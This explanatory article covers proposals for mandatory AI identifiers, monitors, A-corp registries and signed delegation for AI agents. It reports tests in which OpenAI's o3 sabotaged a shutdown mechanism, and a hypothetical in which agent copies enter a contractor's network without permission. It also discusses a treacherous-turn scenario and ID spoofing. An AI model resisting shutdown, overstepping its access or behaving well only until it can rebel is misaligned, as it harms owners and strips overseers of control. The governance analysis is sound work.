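# Mandatory Identifiers for AI Systems and the Use of AI Monitors to Enforce Rules on Other AIs

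## What identifiers and AI monitors are meant to do

A mandatory AI identifier is a string, usually of letters and digits, that the law would require an AI system to carry so that people can trace an act to that system and to someone responsible for it. An AI monitor is an AI system that checks what another AI system writes or does for breaches of a rule. Proposals often combine the two, because the identifier helps establish who acted and the monitor helps establish whether the act broke a rule. Both have drawn more attention since companies began selling AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as placing calls or buying goods in several steps with little human direction.

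*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical telephone scam that shows what identifiers are for. Someone sets up an agent to run the scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, some of them on other AI companies' computers, and directs each one to make fraudulent calls through an ordinary telephone service. A victim who later realises what happened cannot tell which system called, who is behind it or whom to ask to stop it. The voice could have come from any of many AI products. The company that runs the product may not know what its customer was doing, and the immediate customer may be another agent, run by a different company.

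If each sub-agent had to present an identifier before the telephone service connected it, the service would store the identifier with its record of the call. When victims complained, the police could read the records, find the companies that run the sub-agents, and follow the links from each sub-agent back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues say identifiers might only save time in this case, because the police could already ask the telephone service for internet addresses and then ask internet providers who used them. The scheme also fails if the scammer picks an AI company that issues no identifiers, or runs the agents on his own machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone service should refuse to connect any agent without an identifier.

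### Models, systems, instances and the people behind them

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, illustrates the difference between a model, a system and an instance. A *model* is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers called weights. An *AI system* is a model together with the software, instructions and tools that make it usable. ChatGPT is a system that has run on several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Microsoft has built OpenAI's models into its own products. An *instance* is one running use of a system, roughly one user and one history of interaction, so a person who opens a new chat starts a new instance. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

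ChatGPT works as an *agent* when it opens a browser, compares flights and fills in the booking form. A single product can be both a chatbot and an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that ChatGPT has one interface for everything from answering questions to acting on websites, and that users may not foresee which requests will trigger real actions.

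OpenAI is the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. The *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for, such as the traveller who wants the flight or the scammer in the telephone case.

People use *deployer* in two ways. For Chan and colleagues, a deployer is an organisation that runs AI systems for users, which makes OpenAI both the deployer and the provider of ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. There, a deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A travel agency whose staff book flights through ChatGPT is therefore a deployer, but a private person booking a holiday is not. In the broad sense, which covers both meanings, a deployer runs an AI system or puts it to use. The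 difference matters because OpenAI can switch an instance off and inspect its records, while the travel agency knows what it asked for and why.

### Attributing, judging and sanctioning

Enforcing a rule against the telephone agents requires attributing the calls to a system and a person, deciding whether they broke the rule, and imposing a consequence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts the technical systems that agents will need into those that attribute actions, those that shape interactions, and those that detect and remedy harm.

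Identifiers are meant to allow attribution, which requires linking a call to the AI instance that made it and linking that instance to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues call the process that creates the second link "identity binding". It involves verifying a legal identity and then tying it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, much as a passer-by can read a car's licence plate without learning who owns the car.

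*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the first problem the law meets when an AI causes harm as "Which AI Did It?" In its hypothetical example, a household assistant sets up a swarm of agents to fix a slow internet connection, and some of them use a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. An identifier recorded at the time of the act would still be available after the agent was gone. Identifiers are less necessary where a service already knows its customers. Banks must verify who holds an account, so an agent that pays from the account can be traced to its user anyway. Many other online services know their users only by a pseudonym, and Chan, Wei and colleagues find no comparable means of authentication for dealings between agents.

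An identifier does not help determine whether a call was fraudulent. A monitor could help by comparing the transcript with a rule against deception. In the telephone case, the victims are the first to suspect fraud, though perhaps only after they have lost money. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, describe real-time monitoring, which would let a deployer or a service intervene while the act is still going on. They expect it to work best for clear rules, such as a ban on certain activities or a cap on usage, because the monitor must decide at once. In some breaches, no victim notices anything wrong. If a group of agents coordinates to keep prices high, each agent's behaviour may look innocent, and only the pattern across them reveals the coordination.

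The monitor needs identifiers for that kind of case. A deployer can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agents it runs, but a telephone service sees only what passes through it. When the sub-agents are spread over several companies, no single company sees the whole scam. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could use identifiers to work out which agents were involved together, and raise an alarm when their combined activity passes some threshold.

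Consequences must come from someone with power over the agent or its principal: a deployer who can shut the instance down, a court that can fine the user, or a *gatekeeping service*, meaning a service that an AI needs in order to act, such as a bank, a cloud host or a telephone company. A monitor's report can give them a reason to investigate, and they can use the identifier to find whom to act against. A telephone company that acts alone can cancel the agent's access key and block its internet address, but the agent can then try another company. If every company reads the same identifier, the others can refuse the agent too, and the deployer can see when several complaints concern the same agent, although it may still ignore them.

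The usual argument for having AI monitors do the work that human inspectors do for banks and restaurants is that AI agents are too fast and too numerous for people to check. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that agents operate at a speed and scale that defy traditional monitoring, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues conclude that real-time monitoring will probably have to be automatic. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. It found that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have grown by over 1,700%. The first figure overstates the number of agents because it includes much older kinds of automated traffic, but the growth worries people who would otherwise rely on inspectors. Some rules can be monitored automatically without AI, such as a usage cap, which needs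 only a counter. A rule against deceiving people over the telephone needs a monitor that can follow a conversation.

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin argued that each AI should have a registration ID and earn rewards for reporting others that misbehave, because soon only AIs would be quick enough to catch other AIs. In 2016, Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni had already called for AI programs that oversee other AI programs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues discussed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs together in 2024.

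### Tail numbers, vehicle numbers and website certificates

Proposals for AI identifiers draw heavily on identifiers that already work. These differ in what they identify and who checks them.

| | What it identifies | Who issues it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft tail number | One aircraft, as entered in one country's register | The national aviation authority | Inspectors, operators, air traffic control |
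| Vehicle identification number | One vehicle, from factory to scrapyard | The manufacturer, in a standard format | Licensing offices, police, insurers, buyers |
| Website certificate | Control of a domain name | A certificate authority | The visitor's browser, at each secure connection |

A tail number is useful mainly because other people file records under it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's incident and maintenance history, which a regulator or operator can consult before deciding whether the aircraft is safe. The number is tied to the registration, though, so an aircraft that moves to another country's register normally gets a new one.

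Each car has its own vehicle identification number, which stays with it, so a manufacturer that discovers a faulty batch of brakes can list exactly the cars it must recall. The number does not name the owner, so the police need the licensing office's records to connect the car and its plate to a person.

A website certificate is a digitally signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. The browser automatically verifies the signature in a fraction of a second and warns the visitor if something is wrong. This assures visitors that the site is the one in the address bar and gives them a private channel to it. A dishonest shop can still hold a valid certificate. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that certificates became the norm through pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations, without a central authority forcing websites to adopt them.

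The certificate is the closest model for checking an AI system's identity, and car registration is the closest model for assigning responsibility. An inspector can compare the number on an aircraft or a car with the number on its papers, but an AI system has no physical body to mark. If it identifies itself with a plain string of text, any other program can send the same string, so a machine must be able to verify the identifier on each request, as a browser does with a certificate. But a valid signature alone would not give the scam victim anyone to sue. Somebody must also keep records that link the identifier to a person. Hadfield and colleagues therefore compare their proposed agent identifier to a licence plate, which is of little use until someone looks it up in the registry.

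### Disclosure, content marking and registration

Laws and proposals about AI contain three duties that are easily confused. *Disclosure* means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. *Content marking* means putting a signal into text, images, sound or video so that software can detect that an AI made or altered them. *Registration* means entering an AI system in a maintained list, under an identifier, with the name of whoever is responsible for it.

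The AI Act imposes the first two as transparency duties. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design their systems so that people learn when they are interacting directly with an AI (European Commission, 2026, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*). The Commission's guidance lists AI agents here alongside chatbots and avatars. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate, but they have until 2 December 2026 to do so for systems that were on the market before August. Deployers' duties include telling people when they show them a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered material that would falsely appear authentic.

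If the telephone agents obeyed both duties, the voice would begin by saying that it was an AI, and a recording of the call would carry a mark that detection software could find. The victim could then prove that a machine had called, but would still not know whose machine it was. Chan, Kolt and colleagues object to relying on disclosure and watermarks (hidden marks in content) because neither identifies a particular system, although a watermark could be made to carry an identifier. Agents also take actions, such as making a bank transfer or a hotel booking, that contain no picture or recording to mark. Chan, Ezell and colleagues therefore treat agent identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks that also covers an agent's use of outside tools and services.

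Registration is meant to identify individual AI systems. Under the scheme in *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026), the lowest tier of registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. But registration helps the victim of a scam call only if the call also carries the identifier. Otherwise, a country could list every AI system on sale and still be unable to match a single call to any of them.

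Staufer and colleagues examined how far 30 AI agents identified themselves at the end of 2025, before the European duties applied. They relied on public documentation and correspondence with the developers, so some products may do more than they found. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Only three supported watermarks in generated media. Seven published a stable name and a range of internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

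## What counts as one AI system when it is given a number

A law that requires AI systems to carry identifiers must specify what gets its own identifier. Cars are easy to count even when they are identical, so a manufacturer knows how many numbers to issue. AI systems are harder to count because they can copy themselves, and the copies can work together, combine or disappear within minutes. Arbel and colleagues show how quickly the count becomes uncertain with a household example, in which a swarm of agents sent to fix a slow internet connection ends up on a defence contractor's network.

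The assistant in the example is a future version of Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. When the user agrees to let it improve the connection, it starts seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the connection, while others consult a network-analysis service that runs on GPT-7, a hypothetical model from another company, OpenAI. A group of cheap agents running Qwen, an open-source model, probes the router and looks for access points nearby. The logs later show that an AI identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the proposed routes, but nobody claims that AI as their own.

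The household's assistant and its seventeen copies make eighteen Claudes. They might count as one agent, since they began as identical copies and served the same request, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 service might be a separate agent because another company makes its model, or part of the same agent as the Claudes because it worked so closely with them.

### Copying, merging and gradual replacement

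People can usually tell humans apart by their bodies, but no single piece of hardware can identify a language model, because one conversation with it can move between chips in several data centres.

Copying causes further trouble because a system has several parts that can be copied. Copying only the weights produces a system with the same abilities but no knowledge of the household. Copying the instructions and the whole conversation as well produces a second assistant that continues from the same point. From then on the two can behave differently, and neither has a better claim to be the original. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, calls this split a branch. The reverse is a merge, which the paper illustrates with a program that takes questions from two users, makes the users' instances debate each other, and gives both users the result.

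An assistant that runs for years can also change piece by piece, as its provider updates the model, rewrites the instructions and lets new memories accumulate. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank in turn. Other instances exist only for as long as a router test takes. Since researchers cannot yet determine a model's goals from its weights, an investigator has to judge from behaviour whether two copies were pursuing the same thing. That judgment may be wrong, because copies may behave alike despite having different goals or differently despite sharing one.

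### What an investigator could learn from each number

Suppose the contractor's logs contain a number for whatever connected to its network. What the investigators can learn from the number depends on what it refers to.

| What has the number | What the investigators learn | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some copy of Claude 6.1 made the connection | Which of the products and customers using that model was involved |
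| AI system | A certain version of Anthropic's agent product made it | Which of the product's many conversations it came from |
| Instance | One particular copy out of the eighteen made it | Who the user is, unless the deployer's records show it, and which other copies helped |
| Persistent agent | This household's assistant made it, even if its model has changed since | Which copy acted, and on what instructions |
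| Legal owner | A named person or company answers for it | Which AI acted, and whether it is still running |

If the fault lies in the model, the model's number is the useful one, because every product built on that model may need correcting. A system number can be used to find the right safety tests and documentation. An instance number would let Anthropic stop one conversation and read its records without cutting off other customers. A website deciding whether to deal with the assistant would want to know about its past behaviour, which requires a number that lasts. A victim seeking compensation mainly needs to know who the owner is.

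None of these numbers would reveal the GPT-7 service's role. If a Claude copy joined the contractor's network because the service gave it bad advice, the contractor's log would contain only the copy's number. Investigators would also need a record of the exchange between the two companies' systems that identifies both by number.

A persistent agent is particularly difficult to number, because a program that copies itself can copy its number too. One remedy is to tie the number to hardware. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that is not yet a standard, describes identities whose keys sit in a security chip or smart card that nobody can clone, so creating a hundred identities takes a hundred devices. Agents without such hardware could still register, at a lower level of trust. The seventeen copies would therefore have to share the assistant's identity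 or register at the lower level. This makes it expensive to invent many agents, but the number of identities is then closer to a count of devices than of agents.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity that combines a fingerprint of the model, measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, an identifier based on the agent's own cryptographic key, and a signed delegation from a human. The behavioural measurements are meant to catch anyone who registers one model and secretly runs another. Each agent would generate its own identifier, because Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents that people can clone or retire at machine speed on platforms that do not trust one another. In the household case, the eighteen Claudes would share a model fingerprint and might well behave alike, but their identifiers would tell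 them apart and the delegation would lead to the user. However, generating identifiers takes almost no effort, so the number in use would be a poor guide to the number of agents.

### An identifier with information attached

Chan and colleagues give the number to the instance. Their AI ID combines an identifier with attributes, which can be any information about the instance that might help someone dealing with it. The ID can contain an attribute, such as the deployer's name, or link to one, such as a database of past incidents. An attribute may concern this one instance, everything the same user runs, or every version of the system. They suggest starting with links to the system card (the provider's published description), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instances that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's identity only where the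 stakes are high, for example when a company's AI works on critical infrastructure.

The identifier takes the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and each has its own second part. The household's assistant might be `claude-6.1-agent:5000` and its copies `claude-6.1-agent:5001` to `claude-6.1-agent:5017`. The first part should change whenever the underlying model changes, so ChatGPT on GPT-4 and ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 would count as different systems.

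A deployer can easily issue a new identifier when a user presses "new chat". For less obvious cases, Chan and colleagues reason from cause and effect. Earlier events in a conversation can influence what the AI does next, but another user's conversation cannot, unless the two interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. A user who reopens a saved chat should therefore get the old ID back, because the chat's past incidents and instructions still help explain the AI's behaviour. A new ID linked to the old one would also work.

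When a user asks for a second answer to the same question and then continues from both answers, the two conversations share a past but no longer affect each other. Each gets its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor. A composite, a new instance assembled from existing ones, also gets a new ID and links to its components, because those may keep running separately. Fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) can change every later conversation, so a fine-tuned system needs a new system identifier that links to the original's.

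Under these rules, each of the seventeen copies has its own ID and a link to its parent. An investigator who finds number 5012 in the contractor's logs can follow the link to 5000 and ask Anthropic who its user was. The GPT-7 service needs an ID from the company that runs it. Because the service is built on OpenAI's model, Chan and colleagues would also have the company pass on the information in OpenAI's ID.

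A deployer cannot link two instances if it cannot see how they are related. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, or write a program that combines the outputs of two companies' instances without either company noticing. A deployer could search for similar inputs from the same user, but it would have to analyse customers' conversations, which Chan and colleagues think may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. The Qwen agents are a larger gap, because no deployer issues them an ID if they run on the user's own computer. Chan and colleagues suggest that such users could request an ID from an automatic service, but leave the details to future work.

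An ID can also be genuine and lead to the wrong information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so an ID that linked to that card would have led to a description of an older version. When Anthropic replaces Claude 6.1 with its successor, the part of the identifier before the colon changes, and only a link between the old ID and the new one would show that the household still has the same assistant. All of these rules depend on digital signatures to prevent forgery.

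### Thin and thick identity

An investigator who traces copy 5012 to its user has established what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a connection between an AI's act and a human principal. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. A court needs this connection even when nobody intended any harm, because it cannot consider whether a user was careless until it knows whose AI acted. Arbel and colleagues also expect people to resist thin identity. Anyone who makes or uses agents risks liability and so has some reason to keep the agents' acts hard to trace, and starting another copy of Claude is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

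Thick identity means identifying the AI itself as a lasting actor with reasonably consistent goals. Arbel and colleagues want it because they expect human liability to prevent only some of the harm. The household's user did not foresee the intrusion, and checking every decision of eighteen copies would have defeated the purpose of having an assistant. Arbel and colleagues compare holding only humans liable to a system in which a court could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but could never punish the employee. They argue that a competent AI that pursues goals will avoid whatever brings a penalty, if the penalty makes those goals harder to reach.

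The penalty must fall on the right AI. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and hand Betty her property so that no court can seize it. Courts should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Likewise, if the eighteen Claudes want only a faster connection, they lose little when copy 5012 is shut down. If each wants to be the one that delivers the faster connection, they are rivals and count as separate agents.

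Some evidence suggests that AIs' behavior depends on what counts as "themselves". Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern to their copies. But the models could equally be reacting to dramatic wording, so the tests are weak support for dividing AIs into legal persons.

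The law could settle who should pay for an AI's act without anyone determining which agent did it. If it made users pay for whatever their assistants set in motion, investigators would have to trace the intrusion to the household, but nobody would have to decide whether the Claudes were one agent or eighteen. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), which defends thick identity, therefore goes too far when it argues that every view about who should pay presupposes that somebody has identified the agent.

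Desai and Riedl (2026) offer a different reason to doubt that courts need to deal with AIs directly. They argue that modern software engineering constrains AI agents in ways arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. Their main example is client-server architecture, in which a program must send its requests to a server that can refuse them. A deployer could use this to block its agents from joining unfamiliar networks, regardless of the agents' goals or number. Arbel and colleagues cite Desai and Riedl for the view that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy agents.

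### The A-corp and its registry

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to supply both kinds of identity. An A-corp is a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, and its founders would have to disclose who owns it. Anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's act. The A-corp could not argue that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions, because no AI inside it would have a legal identity of its own.

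In the household case, the assistant holds the master key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" and gives each copy a token, a digital permission with limits. Copy 1 may inspect the network settings but not change them. Copy 12 may authorise purchases of up to $100. The GPT-7 modules may read the settings to give advice, and the Qwen agents may look at nearby routers and take notes. Each act carries the signature of a key or token, so investigators can trace it through the chain of delegation to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

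The intrusion itself might leave no such trail. The agents in the example got onto other people's networks by entering default credentials, and a router that accepts a default password is unlikely to require an A-corp token.

Outsiders would check tokens against a public registry, which would list each A-corp, its owners and the public keys for verifying its signatures. A bank could confirm in a fraction of a second that an instruction from copy 12 was genuine. The registry could also list the limits of each permission, so that an order for $10,000 would fail like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. Arbel and colleagues think existing state company registries could do this, although they see advantages in a federal one.

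They are less clear about who could look up the owners. They would require any change of ownership to be recorded publicly, as with land. Yet they compare the credential to a credit card, where the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private until legal process compels it to disclose it. In a fully public registry, a shop could look up the owner of any assistant that bought something from it.

An A-corp's owners would normally risk only the value of their stake. Arbel and colleagues favour this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still reach an owner's other assets if the A-corp had too little capital or concealed a fraud. They could also hold an owner directly responsible for wrongdoing that the owner ordered.

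### Whether resource limits would produce coherent actors

The A-corp is designed to supply thin identity, because the registry lists an owner. Thick identity depends on a prediction about how the AIs inside the A-corp would behave. An AI needs resources to pursue any goal, and it needs computing power to run at all. If the A-corp holds these resources, the AI with the master key has reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals.

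Arbel and colleagues imagine two Claude instances, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance controls the A-corp, so it might let the other research car services to the airport, and extend its permissions as trust grows. If it mistakenly hands over full control, both will rush to spend the A-corp's money on their own flights, and the money will run out. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those whose AIs pursue a coherent set of goals. Because paying damages would leave fewer resources for those goals, the AIs in charge would also take care to avoid harm.

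Ordinary firms do limit what new employees can sign for, and badly run firms do fail. But this kind of selection removes only A-corps that run out of money, including honest ones. An A-corp whose AIs all agree on a profitable fraud is coherent and will last until somebody catches it. An owner can also keep an incoherent one running by repeatedly topping up its account. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as legal incentives change, which bears on whether AIs respond to penalties. They rely on economic reasoning for the larger claim that groups of AIs would sort themselves into coherent companies.

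Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* sets out conditions under which money could restrain AI agents. The agent must persist as the same agent, care a good deal about money, and face credible legal threats. The first condition is a difficulty for the A-corp, because Arbel and colleagues expect control over money to help create the persistent actor that Pearson requires at the outset. The registry guarantees that the company persists, but the goals inside it may change with every new copy. Arbel and colleagues could reply that an AI need not survive to be deterred, if it has a goal that the company's future funds would serve. This is plausible for an AI that manages a warehouse for years, but much less plausible for a copy whose only goal is a faster connection this morning and which will be gone long before anyone sues.

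The problem of twins could also arise with companies. If AIs with the same goals run two A-corps, one can take the risks while the other keeps the money. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But elsewhere they describe how humans hide behind layers of subsidiaries, and the limited liability they favour would make that more rewarding. Their best answer is that courts should be quick to make owners pay when they use A-corps in this way, which relies again on thin identity.

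Arbel and colleagues address the complaint that they treat AIs as people. They say their argument needs only the behavioural claim that AIs act to bring about certain results, not that AIs feel fear or satisfaction. This removes the philosophical objection, but the argument still depends on today's AIs pursuing goals steadily enough for a distant penalty to affect their behaviour.

Another objection is that an A-corp might give an AI resources it could not otherwise assemble, and so enable what safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to rebel. Arbel and colleagues answer that the AI would be gathering those resources where courts could see and confiscate them, that lawful ways of getting richer would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in resisting a rebellion. But confiscation helps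 only if someone recognises the danger while courts can still enforce their orders, and an AI that is waiting to rebel would give them little reason to act.

They argue that if successful A-corps gradually took over the economy, governments could tax them and redistribute the proceeds, and humans would keep the vote. They also reject the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's argument for banning algorithms from running businesses, which was that they would mostly be useful for crime. They think A-corps would make crime easier to trace, though this applies only to AIs that use one. An AI that nobody owns could not have an A-corp, and Broughel points out in *operation chokepoint for ai agents* that a related plan to register ownerless agents has to place the duty on the firms those agents deal with.

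### Registration in tiers

Werbach also draws on company law, including limited liability as an incentive and courts' power to set it aside. He treats registration as creating a new legal object, much as incorporation creates a company. The basic tier only assigns a number. Standard registration also gives the agent defined attributes and legal protections that make it worth registering voluntarily. Full registration adds a surety bond, which is money pledged in advance against possible claims, and, for settling disputes, a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read.

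The two plans differ on technology and on whether registration should be mandatory. Werbach would keep the registry on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Arbel and colleagues consider blockchain's distinctive features a drawback here, because its designers wanted to do without governments and protect anonymity. Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, so the scheme could sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require A-corps, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to insist on a registered one.

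The bond has an advantage over the A-corp's incentives because money set aside can compensate a victim even if the AI doesn't care about losing it. The contractor could be paid without anyone establishing what the Claudes wanted. Someone would still have to decide how many registrations the household needs. If the assistant and its copies shared one registration, one bond would cover all eighteen Claudes. Registering them separately would require seventeen more bonds for about twenty minutes' work. Neither arrangement would cover a mistake by the GPT-7 service unless its operator had also registered.

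## How an identifier is made hard to forge

An investigator who finds copy 5012's identifier in the defence contractor's logs still has to establish that copy 5012 sent it, because anyone can type a number into a message. Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an AI ID. The ID must be unchanged since its author created it. The named author must be the real author. The ID must belong to the instance that presents it. The recipient must trust the author, who will usually be the deployer.

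Attackers can break the first three conditions. In *tampering*, an attacker alters an ID on its way to the recipient, perhaps by deleting a link to past incidents. In *ID spoofing*, the attacker writes a new ID and claims that Anthropic issued it. In *instance spoofing*, the attacker attaches a genuine ID, such as 5012's, to a different agent. Instance spoofing is the worst for the household, because the evidence points to an innocent user. Chan and colleagues warn that such a user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

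The encryption that protects ordinary web connections already prevents tampering in transit. The ID's author can sign it digitally to guard against ID spoofing. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent because it requires tying the ID to what the instance sends. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, an industry standard that binds signed statements about origin to a piece of content, as a way to do this. None of these defences stops a deployer from signing a false statement.

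### Public-key signatures

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message and a secret *private key*. Anyone can verify the signature with the signer's *public key*, which is not secret.

RSA, one of the oldest methods, works with remainders. The signer first puts the message through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different digest. Suppose an order for a router has the digest 2, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The signer raises 2 to the power of 7 to get 128, divides that by 33, and uses the remainder, 29, as the signature.

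The shop raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the digest the shop computes from the order it received. If someone had altered the order so that its digest was 5, the two numbers would differ and the shop would reject the order.

A forger could easily find this private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11 and using those factors to calculate the 7. Real RSA keys use a product of two primes that is more than 600 digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number with today's computers. Newer methods use different mathematics, but they also use the private key to sign and the public key to check. In each case, a successful check shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message.

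### A signed purchase, step by step

Suppose the household's assistant decides that the slow connection needs a new router, and the user lets it spend up to $100. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how the user could authorise the purchase with extended versions of two systems that websites already use. One is OAuth, which lets a calendar service read someone's airline bookings without the airline password. The other is OpenID Connect, which underlies many "sign in with" buttons. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how an agent can sign its requests to websites. Neither proposal covers the whole purchase, but together they could work like this:

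1. The user signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token (a small digital document) that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the assistant with the same provider. A second token describes the assistant, with its identifier and perhaps its documentation and known limitations.
3. The user signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits. It might allow one router from this shop, for at most $100, before six o'clock. It also gives an address where the shop can ask whether the user has withdrawn the permission.
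4. The assistant sends the order with its tokens and signs the request with its own private key. Three extra lines in the request contain the signature, a list of what it covers and when it expires, and the web address of the public key.
5. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and verifies the signature. It then verifies the tokens, compares the order with the limits, and checks that nothing has expired and that the user has not revoked the permission.
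6. The shop records the order along with the identifier and tokens. In a dispute, it can show that the user authorised this assistant and that a holder of the assistant's key placed the order.

A token has to specify the key that must accompany it, so that someone who copies the token cannot use it with a different key. A July 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) defines a way to bind OAuth tokens to a key that the client holds.

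Meunier and Major require the signature in step 4 to cover the shop's domain name, but not the particular page or the contents of the order. Anyone who observed a request signed this way could reuse the signature for a different order at the same shop until it expired. They recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours. An agent may also sign the page address and a digest of the contents, but the draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A shop that sells to agents would need to require both. It would also need to give each order a number that it accepts only once, or an attacker could send the same order again.

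The shop's software can compare a price with $100, but it cannot reliably apply an instruction such as "don't buy anything unsuitable". South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then approves. They would start with the resources an agent may use, such as folders, accounts and websites, because these are easier to list than every task an agent might attempt. The user could instead approve each step, but people who receive many such requests start to accept them without reading. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the same warning, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

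A limit on total spending is harder to check than a limit on one order. The shop can see that this router costs less than $100, but not whether the assistant has already spent $100 elsewhere. The user's bank or card company would have to enforce the total.

### Passing permission to sub-agents

The assistant might have copy 12 make the purchase. If the copy signs with the assistant's key, the shop cannot tell the two apart, and an instance number in the request proves little. The copy therefore needs its own key and a signed statement from the assistant that passes on part of the permission.

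The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published a design in which each handover leaves a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what. A handover can reduce permissions but never extend them. If the assistant lets copy 12 spend $60, copy 12 cannot let a helper spend $80. The shop can follow the signatures back to the user without contacting a registry.

However, a shop that contacts nobody will not learn that the user cancelled the permission ten minutes ago. The usual compromise is to make permissions expire quickly. If copy 12's permission lasts five minutes, the user seldom needs to revoke it, but an agent that works all day must keep getting new ones.

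Existing systems work less well with several handovers than with one. NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can let one party act for another, but that it does not establish who is accountable when agent A delegates to agent B and B calls agent C. Meunier and Major allow several parties to sign the same request, but specify that an additional signature does not express delegation or consent. If both the household's assistant and the GPT-7 service signed a request, the shop would know that both had taken part, but not which had authorised the other.

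### Who vouches for the key

A forger can make his own pair of keys and claim they belong to the household's assistant, so the shop needs a way to recognise the real one. This is easy with a *local identifier*, which has meaning only within one service. The shop opens an account for the assistant, gives it a secret access token and recognises it by that token afterwards. But another shop cannot use the token to look up earlier complaints about the assistant. A *global identifier* refers to the same agent everywhere, so a shop must rely on others to connect the identifier with a key.

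Certificate authorities do this for websites. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so one failure can do widespread damage. In 2011, intruders used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue a false certificate for Google's domains, and browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists in response.

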